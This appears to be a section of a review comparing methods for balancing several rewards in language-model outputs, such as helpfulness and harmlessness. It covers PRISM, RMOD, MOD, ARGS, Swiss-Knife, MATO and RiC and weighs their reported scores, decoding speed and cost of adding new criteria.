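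Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* that training on a merged reward is the wrong way to handle conflicting rewards, because each one pulls the model's parameters in its own direction and the resulting compromise does poorly on all of them. Their method, PRISM, trains one language model with a short learned prefix for each reward. Adding a prefix steers the model toward that reward. A separate prefix makes the model write answers that fail on at least one reward.

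During decoding, PRISM combines the logits from all these versions of the model:

combined logit = α₁ × logit₁ + α₂ × logit₂ + … − γ × failure logit,

where the α weights add up to 1 + γ. Without the last term, this is MOD's product rule. The last term lowers the probability of tokens that the failure version favours. At γ = 0.05, the value in the paper's test of user weights, a token ten times as likely under the failure version as under the others loses only about 11% of its relative probability.

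PRISM is a decoder as well as a training method. It processes all the versions in one batch, so the delay stays close to that of a single run, but computation and memory still grow with the number of rewards.

The theory supports a weaker contrast than the title of Liang and colleagues' paper suggests. They derive their rule from a weighted sum of rewards, so, as with MOD, any difference from training on that sum must come from the imperfections of real training. Even in practice, the rewards are not fully separated, because each one still updates the same underlying model.

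On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, PRISM scored higher for both usefulness and harmlessness than three reinforcement-learning methods that merge the rewards, on all three sets of prompts. On Alpaca prompts, for example, it scored 3.17 for usefulness, against 3.03 for the best of the other methods, and 3.65 for harmlessness, against 3.49. On PKU-SafeRLHF, its lead in harmlessness was just 0.02.

On science questions, with rewards for correct answers and correct formatting, PRISM led overall by 17.8 points on a 1.5B DeepSeek model and 0.6 on the 3B Qwen model. The paper reports a lead of 8.0 on a 1.5B Qwen model, but one of the averages used to compute it doesn't match its components. Recalculating that average in the same way as the other rows gives a lead of 2.6.

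The weights had the intended effect in a small test on tool use. Correctness, formatting and reasoning length were each highest when weighted at 0.55, with the other two at 0.25. The test covered only these three settings, which are close together, so it gives little evidence about control over the whole range.

### Training a model to imitate a decoder

A developer can also train a model to produce a decoder's answers directly. Son and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on responses from RMOD, their worst-case decoder. They compared the fine-tuned model with two models trained on equally weighted helpfulness and harmlessness: MO-GRPO, which used reinforcement learning, and MO-DPO, which used ranked pairs.

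| Model | Worst-case win rate | KL divergence from the base model | Seconds per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMOD | 59.1% | at most 27.7 | 3.28 |
| Model trained on RMOD's answers | 57.9% | 8.5 | 0.32 |
| MO-GRPO | 54.6% | 336 | 0.32 |
| MO-DPO | 52.8% | 0.5 | 0.32 |

The imitation was ten times as fast as RMOD, and the 1.2-point gap in their scores could be due to chance. Its lead over the other trained models is not conclusive. MO-GRPO moved extremely far from the base model and MO-DPO barely moved, so better training settings might have improved both. They were also trained to maximize the equal-weight total, while the test measured the minimum.

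A model trained to imitate a decoder learns one fixed policy. To add a criterion or focus more strongly on the lowest-scoring one, the developer has to generate new answers with the decoder and train the model on them. This would be less of a drawback for RMOD than for most decoders, because RMOD doesn't take weights from the user. To keep user weights, a developer could run a weighted decoder at many settings and include the weights in the training prompts. The resulting model would be much like RiC, with the decoder supplying the training examples.

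### What flexibility costs

*Swiss-Knife* reports the speed of several decoders on a shared 7B base model. The unsteered model generated 24.5 tokens per second, MOD 8.08, ARGS 4.05 and Swiss-Knife 2.13. At those speeds, a 200-token answer takes 8 seconds without steering, 25 with MOD, 49 with ARGS and 94 with Swiss-Knife. Swiss-Knife spends most of its time scoring seven candidates against three criteria at every step. With one criterion, it reached 4.83 tokens per second.

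The next table lists these results alongside those from *MATO* and from Son and colleagues. Hardware and models differ between papers, so each ratio compares a method with ordinary decoding in the same paper.

| Method | Time per token, ordinary decoding = 1 | What a new criterion requires |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria in the prompt | about 1 | A sentence |
| RiC | 1 | Retraining the model |
| Model trained on RMOD's answers | 1 | New answers and retraining |
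| MOD | 2.4 with two criteria, 3.0 with three | Another tuned model |
| MATO | 3.2 with two criteria | A sentence |
| ARGS | 6.0 | Another reward model |
| RMOD | 10 | A reward model and new value estimates |
| Swiss-Knife | 11.5 | Another adapter |

Swapping one of Swiss-Knife's adapters takes 0.05 milliseconds, and changing the weights adds no overhead. The researchers recommend Swiss-Knife for applications whose objectives change faster than developers can retrain the model and where speed isn't the main concern. But a developer can change a prompt just as easily and keep nearly the full speed. The slower decoders therefore need to provide better answers or more reliable control to justify using them, and changing Swiss-Knife's weights had little effect on its text.

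### The argument for control at inference time

*Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that control has to move to deployment because developers can't retrain a large model for every set of preferences. Pluralistic alignment means serving people with different values instead of assuming one standard preference. The paper draws on multi-objective reinforcement learning for objectives that people may trade off, and on safe reinforcement learning for constraints that should be non-negotiable. Training would produce reusable representations of objectives and safety limits, and each user's preferences would be added afterwards.

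Retraining is too expensive only if each weighting needs its own model. Prompting and RiC avoid that just as a special decoder does, so the expense is an equally good argument for all three.

Non-negotiable constraints are a better reason to use a control outside the prompt. Users can try to talk a model out of following an instruction, but they can't change a filter that checks finished responses. Filters also make mistakes, as the experiments on safety hacking showed, but a developer can measure their errors separately from the model's.

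### From small open models to commercial assistants

Users of commercial chat assistants mostly state their preferences in words, either during the conversation or in saved instructions that the software adds to the prompt. Outside developers usually can't run a token-by-token decoder on these models, because it needs probabilities for many possible tokens and the companies reveal few or none. They can still use best-of-N, which needs only finished responses.

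Nearly all experiments comparing these approaches used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and their results conflict on what happens as models improve. On Qwen3 models, MATO's lead over prompting was 0.21 points at 0.6B, 0.11 at 8B and 0.39 at 32B, so it didn't shrink steadily with size. But PRISM's lead over other training methods nearly disappeared on the 3B model, and contrastive prompts added less after reinforcement learning.

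Commercial models have had much more training in following instructions than most of these models, which probably makes prompting more competitive with decoding. That training could also help MATO, whose rewards come from the model's own response to instructions. But in decoders with separate reward models, a small reward model may give a low score to a correct answer from a much stronger model because it can't evaluate the reasoning.

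The extra computation is easier to estimate. With four preferences, MATO needs six predictions from the model for every token: one without instructions, one with all the instructions, and one for each preference. Each prediction takes more computation with a larger model.
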